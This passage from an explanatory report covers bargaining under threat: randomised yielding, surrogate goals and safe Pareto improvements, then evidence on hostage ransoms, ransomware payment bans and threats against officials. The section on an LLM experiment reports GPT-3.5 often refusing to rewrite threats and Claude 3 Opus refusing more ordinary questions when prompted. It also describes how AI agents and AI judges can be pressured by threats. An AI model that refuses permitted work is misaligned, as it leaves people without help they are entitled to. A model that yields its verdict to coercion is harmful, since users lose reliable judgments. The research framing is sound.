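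A target can treat threats the same way, by yielding slightly less often than the threatener's break-even rate. That rate was 25% in the original example, so she could yield 24% of the time and the threatener would still lose an average of 1.2 per threat.

In some conflicts, the target of a threat can yield almost every time and still leave the threatener worse off than if he had compromised. Suppose that in Chicken a driver gains 5 if only the other swerves, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve they get nothing, and if they crash each loses 100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If one driver throws out his steering wheel instead, the other can swerve 97% of the time. He then averages 1.85, which is less than he would get from the coin toss. The other driver crashes 3% of the time, whereas she would crash every time if she never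 yielded.

This works because a crash would be so bad for the driver who made the threat. But when a company has far more to gain than to lose, the reviewer can yield only so rarely that the rule is practically a refusal policy.

### What the rule requires

The threatener has to know the rule before he decides whether to make a threat. The target also has to choose at random, and others have to believe that she did. A frightened reviewer could claim that she yielded because of a dice roll. If the roll requires her to refuse, she will be as tempted to give in as anyone with a refusal policy. An official who admitted to rolling dice over a hostage would also be accused of gambling with someone's life.

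She also needs a good estimate of the threatener's payoffs. Suppose she yields 24% of the time because she thinks he stands to gain 100, but the true figure is 150. He then makes an average profit of 10.8 per threat. A threatener who knows her rule therefore has a reason to understate his gain and exaggerate his costs. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, the safest version of the rule is never to yield.

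### Objections to the rule

One problem is that a proposer may be able to make a second offer. Suppose the responder applies the rule to his first offer and then insists on $5. He can open with $1, which she accepts about 56% of the time, and offer $5 if she rejects it. On average, he gets about $7.20 and she gets about $2.80. She could refuse to consider second offers, but then she would also turn down someone who returned in good faith with a better offer after learning something new.

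The rule also tells her to treat a threatener who has bound himself to carry out his threat the same as one who hasn't. Critics point out that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, so threateners have a reason to make themselves just as unable to change course. For example, a company might send an employee who has no authority to negotiate. Defenders answer that she should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody rolled at her to make her swerve. That seems right, but she may not have time to find out where the boulder came from.

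A more serious objection is that threateners can ignore the target's commitments too, which leads back to the commitment race. Randomising makes a clash of commitments less harmful in games like Chicken, because the target usually swerves, but it does not determine who wins the race.

### How a surrogate goal works

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. The name comes from a 2017 post by Tobias Baumann. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an example about two business rivals.

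Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice could threaten the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent in advance to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

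Alice loses nothing by switching to the new threat, because it costs her the same to carry out, the agent is equally likely to yield, and she gains the same if it does. Suppose that Bob loses 100 by leaving the market and 300 if the advertisements run, and that his agent yields half the time. He loses an average of 200 per threat without the surrogate goal, but only 50 with it. Baumann acknowledges in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that Bob still loses the market as often as before.

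Since the two threats are equally good for Alice, she might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to yield to that threat, or slightly more likely to yield if she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal also must not distract the agent from its work. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres almost never exist, so an agent with this goal would rarely act on it unless someone threatened to make one.

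### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced a more general version of the surrogate goal, called a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines this as a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were.

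A common obstacle to compromise is that each side expects the other to yield. If two players of Chicken each expect the other to swerve, both will reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, because each thinks it can do better by daring. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes an agreement that both should still accept. Each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

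| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They should therefore make the same choices, and neither can end up worse off, even if they disagree about who would have won.

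The extra value comes from an option the second player would never normally use. He can concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and himself nothing. Under the agreement, he concedes unless both wrote "dare", and in return the first player pays him 3, 4 or 5, depending on what they wrote. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

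Agents could also agree to bargain as usual but, if bargaining fails, simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that look for a better outcome for both sides when their original strategies would lead to conflict. Each side would choose such a program under certain assumptions about what the other will do, in particular that the other won't bargain harder because conflict has become less harmful.

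### Why a threatener might ignore the surrogate goal

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about it. People usually infer what an agent wants from what it does. But Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a good surrogate goal should hardly affect the agent's behaviour, so Alice has little evidence that it is real. The agent could waste some resources on the goal to convince her, but building AI systems whose goals others can inspect would be better. If Alice isn't convinced, she threatens to run the advertisements, and Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

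The threatener may also know something about his costs that the target doesn't. Suppose the threatener in the original example can secretly do the real harm for 18 instead of 20. He will then prefer doing the real harm to burning 20. The target could get him to switch to burning money by responding as strongly to burning 15 as to 20 spent on real harm. But his break-even rate would then fall from 25% to about 22%, so threatening her would be profitable in more cases. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) set out to model this kind of private information.

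The most difficult problem is that once a failed threat no longer hurts Bob, he will be tempted to have his agent refuse every time. If Alice foresees this, she will go back to threatening to run advertisements. Bob therefore has to commit his agent to yielding as often as it would have if the advertisements were the only possible threat, but nobody can observe how often that is. He could hire a negotiator whose pay falls by the same amount whether Alice burns the money or runs the advertisements, and let the negotiator decide whether to yield. But he might then choose an unusually stubborn negotiator.

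The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda calls this temptation a form of moral hazard, like an insured driver taking more risks. It suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, since different improvements may favour different agents.

### Surrogate goals in language models

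Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

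They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explain the surrogate goal and tell the model to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the new version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.
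- **Three steps with a trained translator:** this is the same, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model yielded. They then compared how often it yielded to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally yielded to the ordinary threat, and averaged the squared differences. For example, if a model yielded to the rumours 60% of the time but to the burning 40%, the squared difference would be 0.04. A good method brings the average close to zero, however often the model yields.

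Fine-tuning did best on this measure, with the three-step methods close behind and prompting much worse. The order was the same across the models tested, but only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. It also often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step methods gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step methods changed the models' decisions by about 1–5 percentage points and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned first and over 10 if it didn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

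These models were already old when the paper came out in April 2026. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from late 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, though the difference between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 suggests that general ability doesn't guarantee it.

Before the researchers added any surrogate goal, even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Other models seemed never to yield to any threat. The researchers had to rewrite the models' basic instructions to get behaviour varied enough to test. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, but not that its original responses were sensible. It also had no real threateners, so it could not show whether Alice would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money.

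### Comparing the three policies

The table below uses the original threatener. The target loses 100 by yielding and 300 if the threatener carries out an ordinary threat. The table assumes that the threatener punishes every refusal and, in the last row, that he accepts the surrogate goal.

| Policy | Threatener's average profit | Target's average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|
| Yield half the time | +30 | 200 |
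| Always refuse | −30 | 300 |
| Yield 24% of the time | −1.2 | 252 |
| Yield half the time, with a surrogate goal | +30 | 50 |

Flat refusal deters threats best, and it leaves the most room for error. The threatener loses 30 on average, so he would go ahead only if he were badly wrong about his gains or her firmness. Yielding 24% of the time deters him only if both sides have estimated the stakes accurately. The surrogate goal doesn't deter him, because it leaves his profit unchanged.

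If the threatener carries out a threat anyway, the policies rank in the reverse order. A target who always refuses suffers the full harm every time, and one who occasionally yields does only a little better at these stakes. A target with a surrogate goal loses nothing.

Flat refusal is also the easiest policy to check, because a single concession disproves it. A threatener would need to see about 200 responses to distinguish a target who yields 24% of the time from one who yields 30%. A surrogate goal is hard to prove without access to the agent's workings, but threateners have less reason to resist it. Baumann notes that threateners may punish people for adopting policies that make threateners worse off, such as a commitment never to yield.

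For evaluators, the verdict matters most. An AI judge with a surrogate goal would approve an unsafe product as often as before, and the product's users would still suffer. If the judge yielded to threats 24% of the time, users could not tell which approvals were honest. An evaluator should therefore refuse to change a verdict under threat, even if its operator uses one of the other policies for disputes about money.

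Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences. A judge that never yields could also have a surrogate goal, in case a threatener doubts that it will refuse and tests it. This could spare its operator some harm, but it would not protect against a rival who wants to damage the operator's business whatever the verdict, because burning money instead would not achieve that.

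## Have no-concession policies reduced kidnapping and ransomware?

Since 1973 the United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists who take Americans hostage, while several of its allies have promised the same and then paid. Most victims of ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment, now also refuse to pay. The record on kidnapping suggests that paying encourages more of it. But refusing has not made either crime rare, and jihadist kidnappers have killed a much larger share of hostages whose governments refuse to pay than of those whose governments pay.

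### How the American policy began

In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the Brazilian government freed 15 prisoners to get him back. Kidnappers there later won the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. According to Jenkins (2018) in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Washington accepted such deals at first because it held host governments responsible for protecting diplomats. Jenkins has studied hostage-taking since 1972, mostly for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

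In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, Senator Robert F. Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked about Sirhan, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and hours later killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of whether refusing would deter kidnappers.

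The policy forbids the government to offer ransoms, prisoner releases, policy changes or other concessions, but it has large gaps. *‘No Concessions’?* (Gilbert, 2019) points out that the United States negotiates when the captor is a foreign state or the hostage is a soldier. It also lets other people pay, and it permits ransoms to groups it has not designated as terrorist organisations. Paying a designated group can break the law, but as of 2019 prosecutors had never charged an American for paying a ransom. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) explains that the government therefore saw no contradiction in trading Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl in the same year it refused to pay for James Foley, a journalist whom the Islamic State murdered. The distinction may be less clear to kidnappers abroad.

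### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016) provides the best statistical evidence for refusing. Brandt, George and Sandler compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries known for making concessions. Their changepoint model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an average rate and estimates when that rate shifted. They found that terrorists' successes in winning concessions led to 64–87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26–57%.

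Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in these cases.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for Americans slightly more often than for citizens of the ten countries known for conceding. Jenkins suggests this reflects concessions by other governments and the Reagan administration's secret arms sales. The American record is therefore a fair test of refusing concessions only after 2001, when kidnappers still got something in about one case in ten. Eight of the ten conceding countries also belong to the European Union, so the second and third groups overlap and don't provide independent evidence.

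If conceding increases kidnappings by 87%, refusing reduces them by 47%, not 87%. A country that would suffer 100 kidnappings by refusing would suffer 187 by conceding, so refusing prevents 87 of the 187.

Jenkins found no sign of deterrence in the simple counts. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of British citizens, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Its database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage after 2001 includes 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 British citizens.

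These counts do not adjust for how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could reach. If twice as many Americans as Italians work in a war zone and kidnappers choose at random, they will take about twice as many Americans. Unless we know how many people of each nationality were there, a high American total is weak evidence that refusing concessions fails to deter kidnapping.

The evidence on what happens to hostages is much clearer. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four of its American hostages there died.

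We can put these two effects together. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from the US military academy at West Point, which found that jihadists murdered 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Suppose kidnappers take 100 hostages from a country whose government refuses to pay ransoms, and would take 187 if it paid. At the West Point rates, they would murder 47 hostages if the government refused and about 22 if it paid. Refusing would save hostages' lives only if jihadists would murder more than 25% of their American hostages even after receiving a ransom.

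They might have done so, because these groups were at war with the United States and wanted revenge. The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill using ransom money. RAND notes that Foley's kidnappers reportedly wanted $132 million, more than 200 times what al-Qaeda spent on the September 11 attacks. Still, the figures show that a policy can prevent nearly half of all kidnappings and yet result in more hostage deaths.

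### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings increase after terrorists win concessions, while New America asks whether terrorists take fewer people from countries that refuse concessions. Even if terrorists took more Americans than people of any other nationality, they could take still more if Washington paid.

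The database also contains few cases, about eight kidnappings of Americans a year. Even if the underlying risk never changed, the yearly total would vary by chance between about 3 and 14. Wars and crime waves make it vary more. Jenkins counts 118 kidnappings of Americans in the 1990s, when Colombia dominated the figures, and 48 in the following decade, when most took place in Iraq and Afghanistan. American policy was the same throughout, and a modest deterrent effect would be hard to detect amid a change that large.

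Secret payments make the data less reliable. Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador in January 1971 and released him eight months later, although the Uruguayan government had freed no prisoners. Officials saw his release as a victory for refusing to concede. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that someone had paid the guerrillas £42,000 after secret negotiations. Before that report, anyone studying the case would have counted it as evidence that hostages can be freed without a concession.

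The totals also differ between sources. Gilbert cites French Foreign Ministry figures, from a book by the press-freedom campaigner Joel Simon, in which abductions of French citizens abroad rose from 11 to 59 a year between 2004 and 2008. We would expect such a rise if France's reputation for paying had attracted kidnappers. But the West Point researchers found no discernible increase for France in the database they compiled.

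They concluded that jihadists usually take whoever is available, and that nationality matters mainly after the capture. Gilbert is not convinced. In dozens of interviews, former members of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, told her that they had chosen their victims carefully. They took some people for ransom and others, whom they called prisoners of war, for attention and political concessions. The first group nearly always came home after a payment, while the second suffered much more violence.

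The Islamic State may have made a similar distinction. It asked for several million euros for each European but more than $100 million for Americans, perhaps because it wanted the US government to refuse. If so, paying an ordinary ransom might not have saved the Americans, and the difference in survival exaggerates the harm done by refusing. However, the policy may have influenced how the kidnappers used their hostages, since a hostage whose government will not pay is worth more as propaganda than as a source of money.

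France's experience is weak evidence of what happens when a government becomes firmer. New America counts 16 deaths of French hostages, 12 of them after President Sarkozy resolved in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Some of these hostages died in the rescues or in reprisals for them, so refusing to pay was not the only cause. France also still paid some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014.

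I would give Brandt and colleagues' study the most weight on whether paying encourages kidnapping, because it follows changes over time instead of comparing national totals. Jenkins, who is sceptical about deterrence, also thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. Concessions could encourage kidnapping even though refusing doesn't prevent it, if terrorists have other reasons to take hostages. Many kidnappings in Uruguay, for example, were for publicity and came with no demands, so the government had nothing to refuse.

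### Private ransoms, insurers and the police

When the Argentine government refused to bargain in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Argentine guerrillas could raise $1 million from one kidnapping, while Uruguay's had needed about 30 bank robberies to raise the same amount. The government's refusal seems to have redirected the threats towards people who would pay.

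Companies responded by buying kidnap insurance. Each insurer kept a team of specialists to advise clients and handle negotiations. Jenkins helped run such a team in the 1990s, when it dealt with a new kidnapping about every two weeks. The political economist Anja Shortland, who has studied the London insurance market, argues that insurers try to keep ransoms down because a generous payment for one client raises the price for the others. Their negotiators therefore haggle even when the client could pay the full demand immediately.

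In the original numerical example, halving the ransom from 100 to 50 cuts a kidnapper's profit from 90 to 40 when the family is certain to pay. The insurer makes kidnapping less attractive, though still profitable, and the hostage has a good chance of coming home. Publicity can drive ransoms back up. Gilbert describes a French hostage whose captors had discussed releasing him until they saw mass protests in France on his behalf. Some of them then decided he was too valuable to free without a large ransom, and the price kept rising.

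Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers has reduced kidnapping more than any policy on ransoms. American families routinely pay, and the FBI uses the negotiations to find the criminals. After the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's son in 1932, Congress and the courts made penalties much harsher, the police began catching nearly all kidnappers, and the crime became rare. Italy outlawed ransom payments and froze some families' bank accounts during a 12-year period with 487 ransom kidnappings, but Jenkins found the ban had little apparent effect.

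This fits Selten's model, in which a high risk of punishment deters a kidnapper even if the family will pay. The threat of punishment may not deter terrorists who are willing to die. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce later kidnappings, and they attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

### How firmly does the public support refusing?

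In 2013 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, pledged not to pay terrorists for hostages. Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards, according to *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024). Mertes and his colleagues suspected that governments break such pledges partly because of public opinion, so they ran three online studies with 1,547 Americans in total.

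In the first study, 301 people rated the statement that the government should never concede to terrorists. The average was 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests moderate support. Asked for their reasons, 32% mentioned deterrence, but 43% said the government should weigh each case separately, which would rule out a blanket policy of refusal.

The second study gave 417 people different information before they answered.

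| What participants read about concessions | Average support for never conceding |
|---|---|
| Nothing about their effects | 5.50 |
| They lead to more kidnappings | 5.46 |
| They help hostages come home, but lead to more kidnappings | 4.80 |
| They help hostages come home | 4.46 |

Telling people that concessions encourage kidnapping did not change their support for refusing concessions, apparently because most of them already believed that concessions have this effect, but telling them that concessions help hostages reduced it. In the third study, 829 people read about a journalist whose kidnappers wanted $1 million. Support for refusing averaged only 4.06, and it was about half a point lower if the kidnappers were expected to spend the money on their communities instead of on attacks.

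The participants leaned liberal, and older and more conservative people supported refusing more strongly, so a representative sample might have shown more support. Even so, the results suggest that a pledge to refuse is most popular before people hear how it affects the hostage. A kidnapper can weaken public support for refusing by releasing hostages from countries that pay and letting them talk to the press.

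### Fewer ransomware victims are paying

Ransomware provides far more cases to study than terrorist kidnapping. The attacker breaks into an organisation's computers, encrypts its files, and demands money for the key to decrypt them. Many attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption.

At Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, the annual average share of cases ending in payment fell from 77% to 24% over seven years, according to the *Cyber Extortion Review* from its parent company, Veeam. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) puts the figure for July to September 2026 at just over 20%, slightly above the record low of the previous quarter.

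Other sources show the same trend but sometimes different levels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) collects figures from the telecoms company Verizon and the security firm GuidePoint. The highest estimate comes from Sophos (2026), a security company that surveys victims.

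| Source of estimate | Victims covered | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its cases, July–September 2026 | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint | Its negotiations, July–September 2026 | Under 21% |
| Chainalysis | Victims in 2025 | 29% |
| Verizon | Victims in its 2026 report | 31% |
| Sophos | Victims with encrypted data, 2026 survey | 48% |

Much of the difference may arise because Sophos's payment rate covers only victims whose data was encrypted. Sophos found that 56% of attacks encrypted data. If 48% of those victims paid and nobody else did, the share for all attacks would be 27%, close to the other estimates. Sophos also found that the share of victims with encrypted data who paid stayed at about half over four years. Part of the fall in the other estimates may therefore reflect a shift towards attacks that only steal data, in which victims find it easier to refuse to pay.

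Chainalysis estimates that ransomware gangs received $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, while the number of victims rose by 50% and the share who paid fell from 63% to 29%. If these figures are right, about 31% fewer victims paid, those who did pay paid about a third more on average, and gangs' income per victim fell by 39%. The drop in total income is less certain, because Chainalysis expects to find more payments and raise its 2025 total to around $900 million or more, which would at least match its current estimate for 2024.

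The payment rate could have fallen without victims adopting refusal policies. Many victims can now restore their systems without the attacker's key, and victims have learned that they can't check whether criminals delete stolen data. In 2026, a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal messages exposed several victims who had paid the gang to keep their attacks secret. If paying doesn't keep an attack secret, refusing is the better choice even for a victim who doesn't care about deterrence.

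When an attack shuts down a business, paying can still look sensible. Veeam describes two casino companies that were attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. Coveware's head of security says executives still bring up the comparison when deciding whether to pay.

### Bans on ransomware payments

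On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* predicts that the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets. Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay, but CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* says medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any payment. Organisations that break the ban could face fines, although the government has not explained how it will enforce this.

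The ban would apply to organisations that often pay. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local government victims paid, more than in any other sector. The ban would also make a hospital's refusal more believable, if the government makes no exception when patients are in danger.

Critics doubt that the UK's planned ban on ransomware payments will reduce attacks. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop of 38 security specialists, insurers, lawyers and officials that the British defence institute RUSI held in 2025. Some of them pointed out that most attackers take whatever opportunities they find, and that British victims are probably less than 10% of the world total. If the organisations covered by the ban were 2% of all victims and stopped paying completely, the worldwide share of victims who pay would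 fall from 29% to about 28.4%, which a gang that attacks indiscriminately would hardly notice.

Gangs that choose their victims could attack private companies instead of British hospitals. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts this shift and describes it as a basic weakness of a partial ban. But moving attacks from hospitals to companies might still save lives. The ban would fail more badly if gangs kept attacking hospitals, because a hospital that could not restore its systems would have no quick way to reopen.

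North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022, according to IT-Administrator's *UK*, although Britain describes its own ban as the first of its kind. A good test would compare attacks on those states' public bodies before and after the bans with attacks on similar bodies in other states, but no such study seems to have been published. The British debate has relied mostly on opinion. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to a government consultation supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks.

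The British ban may be difficult to evaluate too. A fall in recorded payments could mean that victims have stopped paying or that they have started hiding their payments, as Jenkins warns families may do when a government outlaws ransoms. Compulsory reporting will also increase recorded attacks on companies even if the true number stays the same, and that increase would look like gangs moving from hospitals to companies. To tell better reporting from a real shift in targets, the government would need a measure that doesn't depend on victims' reports, such as the number of British organisations that gangs name on their own websites.

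### Which of the theory's conditions hold?

Refusal can deter threats only if threateners know about it and believe it. Jenkins attributes 18 of the 356 American kidnappings to remote tribal groups or individuals who probably did not understand US policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. Most of them seem to have been criminals after money, who would not care whether a family or a government paid. Some terrorists who knew the policy assumed that successful rescues were a cover for secret ransoms, so a government that refuses to pay may still not be believed.

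Terrorists often gain from holding hostages even without concessions, since they can use a hostage as a shield against bombing. Ransomware gangs depend more on concessions because they mostly want money, though Coveware warns that they may sell stolen data whether or not the victim pays.

Governments can also make threats harder to carry out. HSToday reports that terrorists took over fewer embassies after governments heavily fortified them and became less willing to concede. Because the two changes happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed, although officials saw the decline as proof that refusing worked.

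In ransomware, by contrast, one of the attackers' costs has fallen. Many gangs buy access to a victim's network from another criminal, and The Record reports that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Suppose an attack costs ten times the price of access, a paying victim pays $59,556 (the median in 2025), and publishing the data or withholding the key costs the gang nothing. The gang would then break even if 24% of victims paid at the 2023 access price, but only 7% at the 2026 price. On these assumptions, a payment rate of 20% would have made attacks unprofitable in 2023 but leaves them very profitable now, and about 93% of victims would have to refuse to pay to deter them.

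## What happens when officials are threatened personally?

Unlike kidnappers and ransomware gangs, who want money, people who threaten officials usually want a decision, and they can offer money for it as well. In Colombia, judges and other officials fighting the drug cartels often received the message "Plata o plomo?" ("Silver or lead?") in their first week at work. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model this choice between a bribe and a bullet in *Plata o Plomo?* and find that threats make corruption cheaper and drive able people out of public office.

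### The official's choice

The model has two stages. In the first, people choose between a public post and a private job. Each person's private wage equals their ability, the public salary is fixed at *w*, and the government hires the most able applicant. In the second stage, a pressure group asks the official for a favour, offering a bribe *b* for agreeing and threatening a punishment *p* for refusing. The official believes the threat, so the group doesn't have to build a reputation for punishing people, unlike in the same economists' 2005 model.

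As in that model, agreeing costs the official something in guilt and the risk of getting caught, here called *c*. The official therefore ends up with *w* + *b* − *c* by agreeing and *w* − *p* by refusing, and agrees if

*b* ≥ *c* − *p*

If *c* is 30, the group has to pay 30 when it makes no threat, but only 10 when it threatens a punishment of 20.

The group would prefer to make a worse threat and pay no bribe, but some officials refuse anyway, and it then has to punish them. Suppose a third of officials always refuse, and that a bribe or punishment of size *x* costs the group *x*²/30 to deliver, because large ones are harder to hide. The group then does best to threaten 20 and offer 10. It spends 3.3 on each bribe and 13.3 on each punishment. Two officials agree for every one who refuses, so the group makes a profit if the favour is worth more than 10 to it. With bribes alone, the favour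 would have to be worth more than 30. Threats therefore make corruption profitable for groups that would lose money using bribes alone. They may also help explain why people who buy political favours often pay so little for them.

### Who still wants the job?

The table shows what happens to an official with a salary of 100.

| | Bribes only | Bribes and threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered | 30 | 10 |
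| Punishment for refusing | 0 | 20 |
| Official who agrees ends up with | 100 + 30 − 30 = 100 | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 |
| Official who refuses ends up with | 100 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Ability of the best applicant | 100 | 80 |

Threats leave honest and corrupt officials equally worse off, because the group pays a bribe only just large enough to make agreeing as good as refusing. If the salary is 100 and threats make the job worth 20 less, anyone who could earn more than 80 elsewhere stays away. The government would have to raise the salary to 120 to attract someone it could otherwise have hired for 100, and no realistic salary makes up for a serious risk of murder. Weaker controls on bribery can also put able people off, because more groups then find it worthwhile to approach officials with threats as well as money.

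The model leaves out people who take a public job from a sense of duty and would accept 80. Even so, two studies of murdered politicians support its main prediction. Daniele (2019), in *Strike one to educate one hundred*, found that after criminal organisations murdered local politicians in Italy, voters in those towns and in others elected people with much less education and experience. Lee (2023), in *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity*, compared Mexican towns whose mayors died in assassination attempts with towns whose mayors survived them. Where the mayor died, tax collection fell by 29%, and the town had to pay staff in their thirties and forties 13% more to keep them.

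### Lawsuits and smear campaigns

In the model, anything that makes the official worse off has the same effect as violence, and Dal Bó and colleagues give lawsuits and hostile press coverage as the main alternatives. In Malaysia, the authorities arrested the former deputy prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, in 1998 and tried him on charges that human rights campaigners considered political. In Russia in the 1990s, seven of the eight largest industrial groups had significant media interests, so they could damage the reputation of almost any minister.

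A malicious lawsuit damages an official's reputation because the public can't tell it from a genuine accusation. If everyone knew that a company sued only the officials who had refused it, being sued would show that an official was honest. But prosecutors and reporters also accuse officials who really are corrupt, and a pressure group can hide its own accusations among theirs. A company that complains about a reviewer's competence benefits from the same doubt, since some reviewers are incompetent.

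### Colombia's mayors and judges

In June 2002 the FARC demanded that 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors resign, and threatened to kidnap or kill them if they didn't. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 (48%) had resigned. León Valencia, a political analyst and former guerrilla, called it "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic". If 48% of targets yielded in the original numerical example, the threatener would make a comfortable profit.

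These mayors could not escape the dilemma by resigning, because their resignations were what the FARC wanted. Other officials may see resignation as an honourable way to avoid both taking a bribe and being killed, but it leaves the threatener free to bribe or threaten their successors.

The Christian Science Monitor's *For Colombia's mayors, it's a year of living dangerously* reported in July 2003 that the FARC had threatened 560 mayors, and that assassins had killed 13 mayors and 70 town councillors since June 2002. Some mayors had tried to resign, but their governors did not let them.

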